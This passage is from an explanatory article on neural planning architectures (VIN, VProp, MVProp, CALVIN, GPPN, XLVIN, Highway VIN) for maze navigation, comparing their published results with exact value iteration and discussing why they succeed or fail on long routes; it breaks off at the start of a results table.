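Exact value iteration probably falls short of 100% because it stops after 20 sweeps. As in the corridor example, the goal does not yet affect the values of states more than 20 moves away. This would also explain why its two scores are identical for each kind of movement, since the agent takes a shortest path from states whose values the goal affects and fails from the rest.

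The Hyper-VIN could have matched these results with the right weights, but this more faithful architecture did worse than the simpler one. With four-direction movement it was 19 percentage points worse on average, although results varied so much between runs that the ranking is uncertain. With turning it was 20 points worse, a gap far larger than the variation. Lee and colleagues conclude that such networks are very difficult to optimize. Training has to find a network that outputs correct kernels for all 225 cells of any maze, whereas a VIN needs only one set of kernels for all cells and mazes.

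The fact that an architecture can represent an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that training will produce it. This applies to the ordinary VIN, which could learn a large enough wall penalty but often doesn't, and to freely trained networks expressive enough to run value iteration.

The Hyper-VIN's errors also show that it didn't simply learn value iteration with a limit of 20 sweeps. With turning, it reached the goal from 94.8% of states but took a shortest path from only 77.6%. Exact value iteration with that limit reached the goal less often, but always by a shortest path when it did.

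The VIN's shortfall with four-direction movement is harder to interpret. In the same paper's main experiments, a VIN of the usual width, with the same kernel size and number of passes, took a shortest path from 93.4% of states, close to the 94.2% for exact value iteration. The smaller network or variation between runs may therefore account for much of the shortfall. Even similar scores wouldn't establish that the two planners compute the same values.

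### How can a VIN beat exact value iteration?

With turning, the VIN took a shortest path from 97.8% of states, while exact value iteration did so from only 85.1%. This is consistent with the guarantee that value iteration finds an optimal policy, which applies once the values have settled. With only 20 sweeps, an approximate method can do better than an exact one that hasn't finished.

Lee and colleagues call the VIN's success at this task unexplained. They looked at its weights and reward maps in a preliminary analysis and found no clue.

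One hypothesis is that the VIN doesn't need passes for turns. For exact value iteration, a state is a position and an orientation, and each turn or forward step takes one sweep. A route of 15 forward steps and 7 turns therefore needs 22 sweeps, more than the 20 available. The VIN plans on a grid of positions, and Ishida and Henriques note that the networks in this experiment handle rotation in a final layer that reads the channels at the agent's cell. If the planning loop ignores orientation, information about the goal could cover the same route in 15 passes.

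Ignoring turns can't be the whole explanation. Exact value iteration reached the goal from only 94.2% of states even with four-direction movement, which has no turns. If the mazes in the two tests were alike, about 6% of positions were more than 20 steps from the goal, and a VIN that gained only by ignoring turns should have stayed near 94%. The VIN's kernels might also carry information diagonally around corners, covering two steps in one pass. Or the network may have learned from regularities in the training mazes to make good guesses for distant cells, which exact value iteration can't do.

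These explanations make different predictions. If turns are the main cause, exact value iteration should fail mostly on routes with many turns, and the VIN should do much better on those routes. If learned guesses matter, the VIN should beat chance in cells that information about the goal can't have reached. The VIN's higher score suggests that it does something different from the exact algorithm with the same number of sweeps. Until someone tests these predictions, the score can't be taken as a sign that the VIN performs value iteration especially well.

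### Value propagation: closing off cells

The Hyper-VIN failed with a very general repair, in which every cell has its own full set of kernels. *Value Propagation Networks* takes the opposite approach and asks for only a few numbers per cell. A small convolutional network reads the map and outputs three of them, each between 0 and 1:

- a propagation factor $p(s)$, which sets how much of a neighbour's value can enter cell $s$;
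- a reward $r^{\text{in}}(s)$ for entering the cell;
- a cost $r^{\text{out}}(s)$ for leaving it.

The planning loop, called VProp, then repeats a fixed update with no weights of its own:

$$v^{(k)}(s) = \max\Big(v^{(k-1)}(s),\ \max_{s'}\big[p(s)\,v^{(k-1)}(s') + r^{\text{in}}(s') - r^{\text{out}}(s)\big]\Big)$$

Here $s'$ runs over the neighbouring cells. For each neighbour, the update multiplies the neighbour's value by the current cell's propagation factor $p(s)$, adds the reward for entering the neighbour and subtracts the penalty for leaving the current cell. It keeps the best result unless the cell's old value is higher. After the last pass, the agent moves to the neighbour with the highest value. The factor $p(s)$ works like a discount that differs from cell to cell. It can be close to 1 on floor and 0 in a wall, which prevents values from passing through the wall.

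A VProp network can still represent a wall in two ways. It can set $p(s)$ close to 0, or keep $p(s)$ high and give the wall a large exit cost. Both work on small maps, but a long enough detour outweighs the exit cost, just as it outweighs the VIN's wall penalty.

A second version, MVProp, removes this option. It has one non-negative reward $r(s)$ per cell, starts with $v^{(0)}(s) = r(s)$ and applies

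$$v^{(k)}(s) = \max\Big(v^{(k-1)}(s),\ \max_{s'}\big[r(s) + p(s)\,\big(v^{(k-1)}(s') - r(s)\big)\big]\Big)$$

Suppose the goal has a reward of 1 and all other cells have 0, with $p = 0.9$ on floor and $p = 0$ in walls. In the first pass, a floor cell beside the goal gets 0 + 0.9 × (1 − 0) = 0.9. The next floor cell out gets 0.81 in the second pass, and so on. A wall cell beside the goal gets 0 + 0 × (1 − 0) = 0 and stays at 0.

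In the example with the 12-step detour, the agent therefore compares a wall cell, which has a value of 0, with the first cell of the detour, which is 11 steps from the goal and has a value of $0.9^{11}$, or about 0.31, and it takes the detour. If the detour were 100 steps long, its first cell would have a value of about 0.00003, which is still higher than 0. The length of the detour no longer matters, as long as the loop runs for enough passes and the computer can represent such small numbers.

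*Value Propagation Networks* compares the three planners after reinforcement learning on maps with scattered obstacles, where hitting a wall ends the episode. Goals were nearby at first and gradually got further away during training. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over five training runs, with 90% confidence margins.

| Map size | VIN | VProp | MVProp |
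|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 63.6% ± 13.2 | 94.4% ± 5.6 | 100% |
| 32×32 | 15.6% ± 5.3 | 68.8% ± 27.2 | 100% |
| 64×64 | 4.0% ± 4.1 | 53.2% ± 31.8 | 100% |

The comparison between VProp and MVProp is the most informative because their loops are very similar. VProp can assign a penalty to walls, and its results got worse on larger maps, with wide variation between training runs. MVProp, which can't assign such penalties, always succeeded. This supports the diagnosis that wall penalties fail to scale, although the two versions also differ in how they represent rewards.

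Unreliable training probably contributes to the VIN's low average of 63.6% here, along with the wall problem. Tamar and colleagues reported 82.5% for a VIN trained by reinforcement learning on 16×16 maps, and *Value Propagation Networks* describes that figure as consistent with the best performance of its own VIN.

MVProp also handled moving obstacles, replanning at every step. After training on 8×8 maps with hostile or randomly moving entities, it still worked on 32×32 maps, where it did significantly better than the VIN. Its reliability depends on stronger assumptions. MVProp has built-in assumptions that every move succeeds unless something blocks it and that each action leads to one particular neighbour, whereas a VIN can in principle learn both.

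### CALVIN: closing off individual moves

A transition probability normally combines where an action would take the agent if nothing were in the way with whether the action is possible at all. Ishida and Henriques model these separately in their planner, CALVIN (Collision Avoidance Long-term Value Iteration Network). Its motion model $\hat P(\delta|a)$ gives the probability that action $a$, if unobstructed, moves the agent by the offset $\delta$. The motion model is a shared kernel, as in a VIN, because a step east has the same effect on any stretch of open floor. A convolutional network takes the map as input and estimates the availability $\hat A(s,a)$ of every action in every cell, from 0 for impossible to 1 for possible.

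The loop first computes the expected reward of each action:

$$R(s,a) = \big(1-\hat A(s,a)\big)\hat R_F + \hat A(s,a)\sum_\delta \hat P(\delta|a)\,\hat R(a,\delta)$$

$\hat R_F$ is a learned reward for attempting an impossible action, and $\hat R(a,\delta)$ is the reward for a successful move. The loop then adds the future value:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\hat A(s,a)\sum_\delta \hat P(\delta|a)\,V(s+\delta)$$

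The cell's new value is the maximum over actions, as usual. The agent must declare its arrival with a "done" action, which, unlike the others, has no future value because it ends the task.

Suppose that $\hat R_F$ is −1, successful moves have no reward and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A step east leads into a wall, so its availability is 0.01, and the cell on the other side has a value of 1. The step scores −0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 1, or about −0.98. A step north has an availability of 0.99 and leads to a cell with a value of 0.3. It scores −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.26, so the agent goes north. The high value behind the wall adds little to the eastward score because the loop multiplies it by 0.01. A VIN would add almost all of that value, so the penalty would have to outweigh it.

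Because CALVIN's availability is defined for each move, unlike VProp's per-cell propagation factor, CALVIN can block a diagonal move between two walls without making either floor cell less attractive.

CALVIN learns from demonstrated routes, like a VIN, and has no labels for walls. Ishida and Henriques found that the standard training objective wasn't enough in practice, even though the network could in theory learn from it which actions are available, so they added two more. One trains the motion model to predict the displacement that followed each demonstrated action. The other trains the scores behind the availability estimate to predict which action the expert chose, and the network turns these scores into availabilities by comparing them with a learned threshold. The expert's choices are an indirect signal of availability, since an expert avoids many moves that are possible but lead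 the wrong way.

In the ranking test, CALVIN failed to rank all legal moves above all collisions in 1.6% of states, while the VIN failed in 24.6%. The next table shows how often the two planners completed the task on unseen 15×15 mazes, averaged over three training runs. In the second and third settings, the agent sees only nearby cells and has to explore. In the third, it also has to turn. The reweighted versions weight steps near the target more heavily, because in demonstrations with exploration, most steps come before the target is in view.

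| Setting | VIN | CALVIN | VIN, reweighted | CALVIN, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole maze visible | 75.6% ± 20.6 | 99.0% ± 1.0 | 77.5% ± 26.6 | 99.7% ± 0.5 |
| Nearby cells visible | 3.6% ± 0.6 | 48.0% ± 5.2 | 1.7% ± 1.7 | 92.2% ± 1.3 |
| Nearby cells visible, with turning | 11.0% ± 1.0 | 90.0% ± 7.9 | 15.2% ± 3.6 | 93.7% ± 6.2 |

The first row is the fairest test of the wall problem, because the agent has all the information it needs. Even there, walls may not explain the whole difference, because a run counted as a success only if the agent declared its arrival at the target, and CALVIN's loop, unlike the VIN's, represents that declaration explicitly. The VIN's poor results with turning also don't refute the hypothesis about the GPPN paper's experiment. In that experiment the VIN was given the whole maze and planned over positions alone, whereas here it had to explore and plan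 over eight orientations in every cell.

CALVIN's lead was smaller when the planners had to build their map from camera images. In large simulated 3D mazes, CALVIN succeeded in 69.2% of runs and the VIN in 41.2%. Another task was to find a soda bottle using photographs that a robot had taken in real buildings. CALVIN succeeded in 70.3% of runs in the training buildings, compared with 61.6% for the VIN. In new buildings the rates were 47.6% ± 6.0 and 45.0% ± 1.0, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

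## What happens when the built-in constraints are loosened?

Hyper-VIN, VProp, MVProp and CALVIN are all designed to bring the planning loop closer to correct value iteration in a maze with walls. Lee and colleagues instead kept the VIN's repeated convolutions but replaced the parts specific to value iteration with a general-purpose recurrent update. The resulting gated path planning network (GPPN) has no value map and no maximum over actions.

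### The planner as a recurrent network

An ordinary recurrent network updates its hidden state $h$ from an input $x$ like this:

$$h^{(k)} = \tanh\big(W^x x + W^h h^{(k-1)}\big)$$

It adds up weighted copies of the input and the previous hidden state, then applies a nonlinear function, here tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Lee and colleagues rewrite the VIN update in the same form. If $X_{[s,F]}$ stands for the patch of a map $X$ that is $F$ cells wide and centred on cell $s$, the two lines of the planning loop become one:

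$$\bar V^{(k)}(s) = \max_a\Big(W^R_a\,\bar R_{[s,3]} + W^V_a\,\bar V^{(k-1)}_{[s,3]}\Big)$$

The reward map is the input, the value map is a hidden state with one number per cell, and the maximum over channels is the nonlinearity. Lee and colleagues list two further differences from a standard recurrent network: connections run only between nearby cells, and the kernels are always three cells wide.

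These choices make sense for value iteration. The maximum picks the best action, the single number is the cell's value, and a three-by-three patch covers every cell the agent can reach in one move. But the design has a known weakness in training, because the gradient has to travel back through all K passes and each pass rescales it. Over 20 passes, halving the gradient each time shrinks it to about a millionth of its size, while multiplying it by 1.5 each time makes it grow more than 3,000-fold. An LSTM reduces this problem because a forget gate close to 1 preserves both the memory and its gradient from one pass to the next. Lee and colleagues therefore suspected that the VIN's instability came from its unusual update, and asked whether a planner needs that update.

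### From the VIN update to the GPPN update

Three changes turn one network into the other. A hidden state $h$ with many numbers per cell replaces the value map, the kernel width $F$ becomes a free choice, and an LSTM replaces the maximum:

$$h^{(k)}(s),\,c^{(k)}(s) = \text{LSTM}\Big(\sum_a\big(W^R_a\,\bar R_{[s,F]} + W^h_a\,h^{(k-1)}_{[s,F]}\big),\ c^{(k-1)}(s)\Big)$$

Here $c$ is the LSTM's memory. The GPPN is a kind of ConvLSTM, the network that Shi and colleagues used to predict rainfall from radar maps, but its input is a maze.

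The networks in the experiments were simpler than this equation. Preliminary tests had shown little benefit from feeding in the reward map at every pass, so Lee and colleagues removed it. Information about the maze and the goal therefore has to be in the hidden state from the start, and each cell's memory has to preserve it. They also reduced the convolution's output to a single channel. Leaving out constant terms, the update then has two parts:

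$$m^{(k)}(s) = \sum_{\delta}\sum_j w_{j,\delta}\,h_j^{(k-1)}(s+\delta)$$

$$h^{(k)}(s),\,c^{(k)}(s) = \text{LSTM}\big(m^{(k)}(s),\,h^{(k-1)}(s),\,c^{(k-1)}(s)\big)$$

The message $m$ is one number, a weighted sum over all hidden channels $j$ and all positions $\delta$ in the patch. An ordinary LSTM at each cell combines the message with the cell's own state. A version with the full ConvLSTM update performed about as well.

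| Feature | Original VIN | GPPN in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| State kept at each cell | One value | 150 hidden numbers, plus memory |
| Nonlinearity | Maximum over channels | LSTM gates |
| Kernel width | 3 | 3 to 11 |
| Reward map | Enters at every pass | Not used during the passes |
| Same weights in every cell | Yes | Yes |
| Same weights in every pass | Yes | Yes |
| Information comes only from nearby cells | Yes | Yes |
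| Fixed number of passes | Yes | Yes |

A GPPN still spreads information across a grid by repeating one local rule, so it keeps much of the structure that suits a network to planning in mazes. Other designs loosen the constraints further. DRC agents, which play Sokoban with stacked ConvLSTM layers, also carry their hidden state from one move to the next. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) repeat a transformer block until the action probabilities stop changing, so the number of passes varies.

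The single-number message makes an exact Bellman backup difficult. A backup uses the largest of the neighbours' values, but the cell receives only a sum. With equal weights, neighbours worth 0.9 and 0 produce the same sum as neighbours worth 0.5 and 0.4. The hidden channels could encode values so that the largest dominates the sum, which would give an approximate maximum.

Finding a shortest path through a maze doesn't require a maximum, though. Suppose each floor cell switches on one channel when a signal from the goal first arrives, and the convolution weights that channel by 1 for the northern neighbour, 2 for the southern, 4 for the eastern and 8 for the western. If a cell's first non-zero message is 4, the signal came from the east; if it is 5, the signal came from the north and the east in the same pass. If the LSTM stores this first message and ignores later ones, the agent can follow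 the signal back to the goal along a shortest path. This would be breadth-first search, without any values or discount. A GPPN with suitable weights could therefore plan correctly without performing value iteration, although the example doesn't show that training would produce such weights.

### Results on mazes

Lee and colleagues generated mazes 15 cells wide by carving corridors that connect every part of the maze. For each maze they then drew a probability between 0 and 1 and deleted each wall with that probability, so the mazes ranged from narrow corridors to almost open floor. They used three movement rules, which let the agent step in four directions, step in eight directions, or move forward and turn by 90 degrees.

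Both networks learned from optimal moves, as the original VIN did, but the training covered every state of a maze at once instead of a few sampled paths. This removes the randomness of sampling, so any remaining differences between the networks are more likely to come from the architecture. The standard training set had 25,000 mazes. The VIN had 600 channels and the GPPN 150, because an LSTM's gates need about four times as many weights. For each network and movement rule, Lee and colleagues tried five iteration counts K from 5 to 30 and five kernel widths F from 3 to 11.

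The next table gives the share of states from which the agent took a shortest path on unseen mazes, with the best K and F for each network.

| Training mazes | Four directions: VIN | Four directions: GPPN | Eight directions: VIN | Eight directions: GPPN | Turning: VIN | Turning: GPPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | 97.8% | 88.1% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| 25,000 | 93.9% | 99.2% | 96.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
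| 100,000 | 97.3% | 99.9% | 97.1% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

The GPPN did better in every comparison. With four-direction movement, its lead was larger when there were fewer training mazes, at 7.5 percentage points with 10,000 mazes and 2.6 with 100,000. Lee and colleagues had expected the VIN's built-in structure to help most when training data were scarce, because a network that already contains the right loop should have less to learn. They suggest that the structure may not help with new mazes, or that the difficulty of training a VIN may outweigh any help it gives.

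The GPPN's lead over the VIN did not always shrink with more data. With turning, it grew slightly, from 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points. With four directions, extra data helped the VIN more in percentage points but removed a larger share of the GPPN's errors. The VIN failed to find a shortest path about four times as often as the GPPN with 10,000 mazes, and 27 times as often with 100,000.

The GPPN still outperformed the VIN on mazes 28 cells wide, scoring 98.3% to the VIN's 93.0% with four directions of movement. In a third experiment, the networks had to infer the maze from first-person screenshots of the video game Doom, and the GPPN scored 94.1% to the VIN's 79.0%. Planning explains only part of that gap, because the VIN-based system was also worse at predicting the layout of new mazes.

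### Stability and wider kernels

The GPPN was more accurate than the VIN and easier to train. Lee and colleagues trained each network three times with 100,000 four-direction mazes and 20 passes. The GPPN averaged 99.7% on validation mazes, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and the VIN averaged 94.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference in stability was much larger in the smaller networks that they trained for the Hyper-VIN comparison, where the standard deviation over seven runs was 0.2 points for the GPPN and 6.6 for the VIN. With turning, however, the VIN varied less in those runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points against the GPPN's 0.9.

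The GPPN also learned faster. With four directions, it first reached 95% on validation mazes after 5 passes through the training data, while the VIN never reached it in 30. With turning, the GPPN needed 6 passes and the VIN needed 14.

Changing the kernel width had opposite effects on the two networks. The table shows the share of states with a shortest path, with the best K for each width.

| Kernel width F | Four directions: VIN | Four directions: GPPN | Turning: VIN | Turning: GPPN |
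|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.4% | 97.6% | 98.4% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 93.9% | 98.6% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| 7 | 92.7% | 99.0% | 92.2% | 99.1% |
| 9 | 86.8% | 99.0% | 91.2% | 99.3% |
| 11 | 87.6% | 99.2% | 87.9% | 99.2% |

A kernel 11 cells wide carries information five cells per pass. With this width, a GPPN scored 93.0% on four-direction mazes after 5 passes, nearly matching the best VIN after 20. The VIN gained little from the extra reach and often couldn't be trained with it. When movement included turning, its score at this width fell to 22.3% with 20 passes, and training diverged with 30.

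One possible reason for the difference is that the Bellman backup looks one move ahead, and no single move takes the agent five cells. The outer weights of a wide kernel therefore don't correspond to any real transition. A VIN could use them to represent several moves at once, but it applies the same kernel everywhere, and whether those moves are possible depends on the walls in between. Lee and colleagues attribute the VIN's poor results with wide kernels to unstable training, which is compatible with this explanation.

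Wide kernels account for only part of the GPPN's lead over the VIN with four directions, because the GPPN was already 4.2 points ahead at a kernel width of 3. They account for all of its lead with turning, where the VIN was 2 points ahead at that width.

### Twenty passes against twenty sweeps

With a kernel width of 3, the GPPN's information moves at most one cell per pass, as values do in value iteration. On four-direction mazes, a GPPN of this width with 20 passes found a shortest path from 97.4% of states, while exact value iteration with 20 sweeps found one from 94.2%. If the GPPN had learned to perform one ordinary Bellman backup per pass, it should also have scored about 94%, apart from lucky guesses.

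The first figure comes from the paper's main sweep over K and F, and the second from its Hyper-VIN comparison, in which the GPPN had a kernel width of 11 and half as many channels. Exact value iteration has no channels, so the smaller networks can't have affected its score. But the test mazes may have differed, and a set with more long routes would lower the score of any planner limited to 20 steps. In the second experiment, the GPPN scored 98.9% and value iteration 94.2%, but this comparison is inconclusive because a kernel of width 11 can reach 100 cells away in 20 passes.

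If the mazes were alike, about 5.8% of states were more than 20 steps from the goal. To reach 97.4%, even a GPPN that made no mistakes on the nearer states would have had to find shortest paths from more than half of these distant ones. An agent 21 steps away needs only one correct move to get within 20 steps, but an agent 30 steps away needs ten in a row, so random guessing is unlikely to explain the longer routes.

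There are at least three ways to do better than a value wave with the same number of passes:

- **Information can pass through walls.** Values in correct value iteration have to follow the corridors, but a convolution reads wall cells and floor cells alike. On a grid 15 cells wide, a signal moving one cell per pass can get from any cell to any other in 14 passes. Every cell could therefore receive the goal's position, even if the route to it is 40 steps long. In a maze with few remaining walls, a step in the goal's direction is usually correct.
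- **Diagonal connections save passes.** As suggested for the VIN, information could cut the corners of a winding corridor and cover two moves in one pass.
- **Dead ends can be ruled out early.** Suppose a cell is 30 steps from the goal and the corridor behind it ends after three steps. A signal from the dead end could arrive within a few passes and mark that direction as useless, which leaves only the correct one. In value iteration, both directions would still have a value of 0 after 20 sweeps.

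The score is a reason to doubt that the GPPN relies only on one-cell backups, but it doesn't show that information crosses walls. The network could rule out dead ends using signals that stay inside the corridors. Cutting corners could even be part of a version of value iteration in which some backups span two moves.

Lee and colleagues didn't analyse the GPPN's hidden states, so their experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. One test would be to move the goal to the other side of a long wall and record the pass at which each cell's hidden state first responds. If the delay depends on the straight-line distance to the goal, information is crossing the wall, and if it depends on the length of the route, information is going around. Even if information does cross the wall, the network might not use it to choose a move.

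### XLVIN: value iteration on vectors

Lee and colleagues dropped the single value per cell because they expected a standard recurrent update to be easier to train. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (Deac, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) also avoids single values, but for a different reason. Its planner, XLVIN ("executed latent value iteration network"), stays closer to value iteration than Lee and colleagues' does.

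Their argument is mainly about planners such as ATreeC, a relative of the TreeQN agent that Hubinger and colleagues discussed. ATreeC predicts a reward for each move and a value for each resulting state, then uses a fixed backup rule to combine them. Value iteration's guarantee holds only if the rewards and transitions are correct. Early in training the predictions are poor, and the backup rule carries their errors into the agent's decision.

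Suppose two moves lead to states worth 1 and 0.8, and the network underestimates the first as 0.7. The maximum then selects the second move. No later step can correct the mistake, because the backup received only the number 0.7 for the first state. Deac and colleagues call this an algorithmic bottleneck. If each state instead has a vector of 50 numbers, an error in some of them may do less harm, because the others still carry useful information.

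XLVIN chooses an action in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the current observation into a vector.
2. A transition network predicts how each action would change the vector. Repeating this prediction builds a tree of possible future states, K moves deep.
3. A graph neural network called the executor updates every vector in the tree from the vectors of the neighbouring states, K times.
4. An output network reads the current state's original vector and its updated vector, and produces action probabilities.

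The third step doesn't require the executor to perform value iteration, so Deac and colleagues trained it to do so in advance. They ran value iteration on random decision processes with 20 states and 8 actions, in which each action leads to a randomly chosen state, and recorded the values after every sweep. They then trained a graph neural network to predict each sweep's values from those of the previous sweep. The network had an input layer that turned values into vectors, a middle part that updated the vectors, and an output layer that turned them back into values. Deac and colleagues kept only the middle part as the executor and froze its weights so that later training couldn't change it. They trained the rest of the agent with reinforcement learning and an extra objective that taught the transition network to predict the vector of the next state.

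XLVIN therefore belongs with the imitated algorithms, whereas the GPPN saw only correct moves.

The main experiments tested learning from very little data. The baselines were ATreeC and an agent that had no planner and used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The table shows average scores over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Training episodes | PPO | ATreeC | XLVIN |
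|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 10 | 104.6 ± 48.5 | 117.1 ± 56.2 | 199.2 ± 1.6 |
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | 100 | −500.0 ± 0.0 | −500.0 ± 0.0 | −353.1 ± 120.3 |
| MountainCar (drive a weak car uphill) | 100 | −200.0 ± 0.0 | −200.0 ± 0.0 | −185.6 ± 8.1 |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 250 | 90.5 ± 9.5 | 84.0 ± 5.4 | 99.3 ± 6.8 |

On CartPole, XLVIN came close to the maximum score of 200. On Acrobot and MountainCar, the two baselines never rose above the lowest possible score. XLVIN did, although its MountainCar score was still close to the minimum of −200. The difference on LunarLander was within the variation between runs. On four Atari games, XLVIN was ahead of PPO early in training, but PPO caught up on one of them, Enduro.

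These results are consistent with the bottleneck argument, but they don't separate the bottleneck's effect from other differences between the models. Deac and colleagues matched ATreeC to XLVIN in everything except how it computes the plan, but that difference has several parts. XLVIN uses vectors, and its executor was trained separately. Its output network can also bypass the plan by reading the original vector directly, whereas ATreeC's policy depends entirely on the result of its backups.

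A more direct test added random noise to the inputs of both kinds of planner on random decision processes. Exact value iteration chose better actions than XLVIN's executor without noise, but the executor soon did better as the noise increased. This supports the idea that vectors tolerate errors, but independent noise favours vectors because errors in different components can cancel out. A poorly trained encoder might distort many components in the same direction.

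Deac and colleagues checked what the executor computes by training an XLVIN on 8×8 mazes and trying to recover each cell's true value from its vector with a linear formula. The formula explained about 85% of the variation in the true values before the executor ran and almost all of it afterwards.

The executor ran for only four steps in this experiment. Had it started with no information, four sweeps of value iteration could have carried information about the goal only to cells within four moves of it. Most of the information about distant cells must therefore have come from the encoder, which receives the whole maze as input. Value iteration can start from any set of values and needs fewer sweeps if they are nearly right, so the result is compatible with an encoder that makes a good first estimate and an executor that refines it. However, the formula shows only that the true values can be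 read from the vectors, and the executor could have improved the estimate by a method other than value iteration.

*Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* reports that XLVIN was competitive with VIN and GPPN in further maze tests on 8×8 and 16×16 grids, even though XLVIN had to learn which cells each move connects.

### Are the VIN's built-in biases unnecessary?

Lee and colleagues conclude that a differentiable planner doesn't need the VIN's inductive biases, the assumptions built into its architecture, to perform well. Their results support this for the maximum, the single value per cell and the narrow kernel. The results don't show that a planner can do without repeated local updates or shared weights, because the GPPN has both. They also don't show which change helped most, because the GPPN adds extra channels and gates together, and the paper doesn't test a network with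 many channels and no gates.

The conclusion also depends on route length. *Highway Value Iteration Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with turning and sorted the test tasks by shortest-path length. The table shows how often the agent reached the goal, averaged over three training runs, with 40 passes on the smaller mazes and 60 on the larger ones.

| Maze | Shortest path | VIN | GPPN |
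|---|---|---|---|
| 15×15 | 1–30 steps | 99.8% ± 0.1 | 100.0% ± 0.0 |
| 15×15 | 30–60 steps | 95.8% ± 0.7 | 96.2% ± 3.6 |
| 15×15 | 60–100 steps | 76.2% ± 1.9 | 65.2% ± 12.4 |
| 25×25 | 1–60 steps | 96.5% ± 1.3 | 99.1% ± 0.2 |
| 25×25 | 60–130 steps | 48.3% ± 4.2 | 28.9% ± 1.5 |
| 25×25 | 130–230 steps | 7.9% ± 3.5 | 1.3% ± 0.6 |

The GPPN was slightly better on short routes and mostly worse on long ones. An average over all states hides this difference because the standard test sets contain mainly short routes, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*. In their own four-direction mazes, 35 cells wide, the GPPN succeeded on 95.7% of routes of up to 100 steps and the VIN on 68.4%, but both succeeded on less than 1% of routes of 100 to 200 steps. A planner with a separate transition kernel for each cell,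 which is closer to true value iteration, solved almost all of these longer routes. It had other advantages, including a training objective that used the length of each route, so its success can't be credited to the kernels alone. Still, given this result, it is hard to argue that the structure of value iteration is useless for long routes.

More passes didn't help the GPPN on long routes. On the 15×15 mazes in *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, a VIN with 100 or more passes failed almost completely, while a GPPN with 200 passes still solved nearly every short task. The gates evidently made the deep network trainable, but it reached the goal in only 50.9% of tasks that needed 60 to 100 steps. Exact value iteration would have solved them all, because 200 sweeps are enough to carry the goal's influence to every cell.

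The GPPN therefore doesn't carry out exact value iteration over long distances, but it could still be running an approximate version. With a discount of 0.9, the value 80 steps from the goal is about 0.0002, so small errors in the hidden state could be larger than the differences between neighbouring cells. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest instead that a network with a weaker bias towards planning may learn patterns that work mainly for short tasks. Both explanations predict high scores on short routes and failures on long ones, so telling them apart would require examining the hidden states.

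## How far can a built-in planner carry information?

The VIN and the GPPN both fail on long routes, partly because each pass moves information only a short distance and the number of passes is fixed.

### The reach of K passes

As explained earlier, a kernel $F$ cells wide carries information at most $(F-1)/2$ cells per pass. After $K$ passes, the reach in a straight line is therefore

$$\frac{K(F-1)}{2}$$

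With $F = 3$ and $K = 20$, the reach is 20 cells. With $F = 11$ and $K = 5$, it is 25 cells. This helps explain how a GPPN with wide kernels could do well after only five passes.

The formula counts cells in a straight line, including walls, but a route has to go around them. Suppose a grid 15 cells wide has a wall in every second row, with one gap in each wall, alternately at the right and left end. The corridor then winds through eight open rows. Walking it takes 14 steps along each row and 2 steps through each of the seven gaps, or 126 steps, although its two ends are 14 cells apart. With three-cell kernels, a signal from the goal can reach the far end in 14 passes only by crossing walls, while a value that follows legal moves needs 126 passes.

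The shortest route between two corners of an $M \times M$ map can take anywhere from about $M$ to $M^2$ steps (Chaplot, Pathak and Malik, 2021, *Differentiable Spatial Planning using Transformers*).

A wider kernel could reduce the number of passes. A patch 11 cells wide contains every cell within five steps of its center, so a planner with the right kernel for each cell could advance five moves per pass and cover the corridor in 26 passes. A VIN can't do this because it applies the same kernels at every cell.

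### Why more passes made training harder

A larger $K$ lets a VIN carry information further, but the VIN that Wang, Li and colleagues trained with $K = 100$ passes solved only 0.8% of even the shortest tasks on 15×15 mazes. Extra passes don't harm exact value iteration, because converged values no longer change, so the failure must come from training.

One cause is that the gradient shrinks or grows at every pass. Even if it shrinks by 10% per pass, less than a billionth of it remains after 200 passes.

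The maximum over channels may add to the problem, because at each cell the gradient flows only through the winning channel. Wang, Li and colleagues measured the entropy of the winning channels, which is higher when the winners are more varied and 0 when the same channel always wins. It was 0.51 with 40 passes, 0.14 with 100 and 0.00 with 200. If one channel always wins, the loop only repeats a linear convolution and makes no choice between actions. This loss of variety could be a result of failed training as well as a cause.

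With learned kernels, the values may also never converge. Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022) point out in *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* that more passes can then take the values further from a solution. Memory also limits the number of passes, because ordinary training stores the result of each one. With 300 passes, the GPPN in Wang, Li and colleagues' experiments needed 103 GB of GPU memory, compared with 3.1 GB for the VIN.

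The point at which training fails varies between experiments. Zhao and colleagues found that using up to 80 passes made surprisingly little difference to a VIN. Wang, Wu and colleagues reported that a VIN with 600 passes solved 45% of tasks with routes of up to 600 steps on 100×100 mazes.

### Highway VIN: shorter paths for the gradient

Wang, Li and colleagues' Highway VIN keeps the repeated backups but divides them into blocks. Each block starts with an ordinary Bellman backup. In the remaining passes of the block, during training, each cell follows a randomly chosen action instead of the best one. Two gates then combine the results:

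- The filter gate compares each later value with the one from the block's first backup and keeps the larger, which discards the effects of bad random actions.
- The aggregate gate takes a weighted average of the filtered values from all passes in the block.

The average connects every pass directly to the block's output, so the gradient can skip the passes in between. In a network with 300 passes, split into 30 blocks of ten, the gradient can cross 30 links instead of 300. The random actions spread the gradient over more channels. After training, the network always takes the best-scoring action, as a VIN does.

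The design follows a variant of value iteration that provably converges to the optimal values as long as the variant includes the filter gate's maximum. This holds whichever actions the extra passes follow. The proof assumes correct rewards and transitions, which the trained network may not have.

The table shows success rates on 25×25 mazes for tasks that needed 130 to 230 steps, including turns, averaged over three training runs.

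| Network | 60 passes | 150 passes | 300 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
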